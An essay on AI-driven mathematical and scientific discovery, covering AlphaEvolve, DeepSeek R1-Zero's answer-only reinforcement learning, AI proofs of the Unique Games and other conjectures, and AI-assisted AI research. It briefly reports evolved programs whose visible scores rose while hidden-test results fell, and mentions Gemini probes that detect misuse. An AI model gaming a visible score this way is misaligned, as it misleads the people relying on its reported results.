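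Unlike games, most problems have no built-in measure of success, so someone has to write a test. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for programs that do well on a test supplied by its user. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far, another program scores the results, and the better ones guide the next proposals. This resembles evolution, except that a model trained on a great deal of mathematics and code proposes the mutations.

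AlphaEvolve's best-known early result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A method based on Volker Strassen's work from 1969 takes 49. For tables with about a million rows, programmers can apply the new method recursively, through ten levels, which reduces the total to (48/49)¹⁰ of what it was, a drop of about 19 percent. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 of 54 table sizes and matched it for 38. In a wider set of mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve found better constructions for about a fifth.

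These were real discoveries, but several studies from 2026 suggest that evolution was only partly responsible for them. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for packing circles at a cost of $28. Informed proposals from a language model and a reliable test were enough to do this without the large archive of programs that AlphaEvolve uses. The system made one request to the model in each round and kept only the best program.

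*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, which produced 10,672 different programs. The most common change was adjusting a number in an existing program. New program structures and borrowed software libraries appeared less often but were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the added lines were exact copies of lines that the same search had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, it typically took only six successive changes to get from the first program to the best one, and most of the other attempts led nowhere.

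High scores could also be misleading. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the scores visible to the search with results on hidden tests for programming contest problems. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests for at least 30 percent of the problems, even as their visible scores rose.

Writing a good test also takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They often understood what they wanted only after seeing what the system did with their first attempt. This weakens premise 2, because people improved their description of the goal during the search. The experts also contributed a lot to searches that look automatic from outside.

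### Rewarding only correct answers

AlphaEvolve leaves its language model unchanged, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that changed its model. DeepSeek took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers software could check. The training rewarded correct final answers and a simple format in which the model wrote out its reasoning first. DeepSeek supplied no examples of good reasoning and did not reward particular steps. It called the result R1-Zero and used what it had learned to build a more polished model, R1.

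For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. This reinforces whatever the correct answers have in common, and nobody has to identify it first.

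On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning became much longer, and it began to check its work, return to earlier steps and try other approaches. It also used words such as "wait" and "mistake" far more often. At one point it interrupted a calculation to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

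DeepSeek's result is good evidence against the claim that research can aim only at what it can describe. DeepSeek described correct answers, and the search found a way of reasoning that produced more of them. But the search wasn't blind, because the model's attempts drew on what it had learned from human writing, and training followed an estimated gradient.

The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are wrong, because they all earn the same reward. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16, but if it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.0016 percent. Training can therefore strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, unless easier problems teach it something that helps with harder ones.

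Later experiments showed how much the results depended on the starting model. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek's starting model already sometimes reflected on its answers. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of similar size in the same way on a number puzzle. One, from the Qwen family, already tended to check its work and backtrack, and it reached about 60 percent accuracy. The other, from the Llama family, rarely did either and reached about 30 percent. After training on examples of checking and backtracking, the Llama model caught up, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. So DeepSeek's reward had selected habits that people had already written down many times.

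### Sharper or genuinely new

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model any abilities it lacked. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is almost exactly the test for a qualitative step, since extra attempts amount to giving a model more time or running more copies of it.

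The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average share solved with 1 attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average share solved with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

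Training has made the model more reliable on problem A but has removed its rare successes on B. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's answers could extend what a model can solve.

One reply is that lucky guesses inflate the original models' results. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained model did better than the original however many attempts each was allowed.

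Other researchers replied by training models for longer or with better guidance. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model nearly always solved some logic puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt, though the original failed partly because of trouble with the answer format. Yiyou Sun and colleagues chose programming problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions gave the model nothing to learn from. When they instead began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, the model made little progress for a long time, then suddenly began to solve nearly all the problems.

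These results show that training can produce abilities the original model couldn't feasibly reach by repeated attempts. A trained model may therefore differ in kind from the model it started as, at least on narrow tasks. But people could already solve these problems, so the results don't show a step above the human level. The last experiment also depended on the researchers' ability to recognise partial success, which let them give the model feedback before it had a complete solution.

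### The Unique Games proof

By late 2026, AI had moved on to problems that people had failed to solve. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot stated in 2002, concerns large sets of equations such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3, where numbers wrap round after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because the value of one unknown determines the value of any other that shares an equation with it. The conjecture says that if only 99 percent can hold at once, it may be too hard in general to find values that satisfy even 1 percent. If so, for many practical problems, no efficient method gets even slightly closer to the best answer than the standard methods do.

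OpenAI released an AI proof on October 6, 2026, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked for years on the conjecture the proof settles. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built up recursively, and called it "alien craziness". She found the text almost impossible to read without an AI's help.

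A code here is a way of writing a message with so much repetition that a few random checks can expose an error. The Hadamard code turns a 10-bit message into 1,024 bits, one for the sum of each possible selection of its bits. The long code has a bit for the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message, which takes 2¹⁰²⁴ bits, a number with more than 300 digits. It allows much more thorough checks but is far too long. Earlier attempts at the conjecture had got stuck using either code, and the AI's construction avoided the limits of both.

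People did come to understand the proof. Moshkovitz studied it with Khot, other specialists and an OpenAI model, and within about four weeks she was giving lectures on it. The new code had looked alien at first, but by then she described it in familiar terms, as "Hadamard with a noise test" (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). A noise test checks, roughly, that small changes to a question rarely change the answer.

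Human mathematicians had also been getting close, and were already finding constructions of the same general sort as the AI's. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a specialist at MIT, heard rumours of the AI proof on September 11. Three days later, he and two doctoral students published a 95-page proof of the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, a weaker statement than the one the AI proved. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they too had used a new code, and that Minzer had worked on related problems for seven years.

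The evidence therefore points to a major discovery by a known kind of thinking. Aaronson reached a similar judgment about a conjecture of his own, on the limits of quantum computers, which an AI proved a few weeks later. He thought people would very likely have proved it given some more years. People have also taken ideas from AI. In the spring of 2026, mathematicians built a new counterexample, inspired by an AI's earlier disproof of a different conjecture (Aaronson, 2026, *Archive for May, 2026*).

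These proofs don't look like lucky finds either. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November, with slightly different bounds. One company may have hurried to answer the other, but both would rarely have found a proof at about the same time by blind luck.

All these successes depended on statements that people had written in advance. Given such a statement, a proof checker can accept an answer nobody has read. When Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 20 months. The checker matters because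 an ordinary manuscript can contain mistakes. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the next day over sign errors and corrected 14 others.

### Research on AI itself

AI systems also help improve AI, and a new kind of mind would presumably have to come from such improvements. In 2025 AlphaEvolve sped up part of the training of the Gemini models it runs on, which cut their total training time by about 1 percent. DeepMind later used it to find new methods for training several agents to play games with hidden information, such as poker. According to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, these methods use mechanisms that people would not readily have thought of and outperform the best existing ones. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues evolved also improved their own tools.

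*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an effort to build better probes, which are small programs that read a language model's internal activity to detect, for example, an attempt at misuse. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe to improve. Both of the programs they selected from its results contained a design much like one they had developed themselves. AlphaEvolve had done the work of a competent researcher, but had arrived at the same kind of answer as the researchers.

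The improvement was also smaller on new data than AlphaEvolve's own scores had indicated. The researchers usually began with a short run, compared its scores with results on data the search had not seen, worked out why the two differed and then started a larger run. A mathematician with a proof checker can skip these steps, but researchers looking for a higher kind of mind would have no such checker. They could correct a misleading score only if they could recognise in some other way that a candidate had fallen short.
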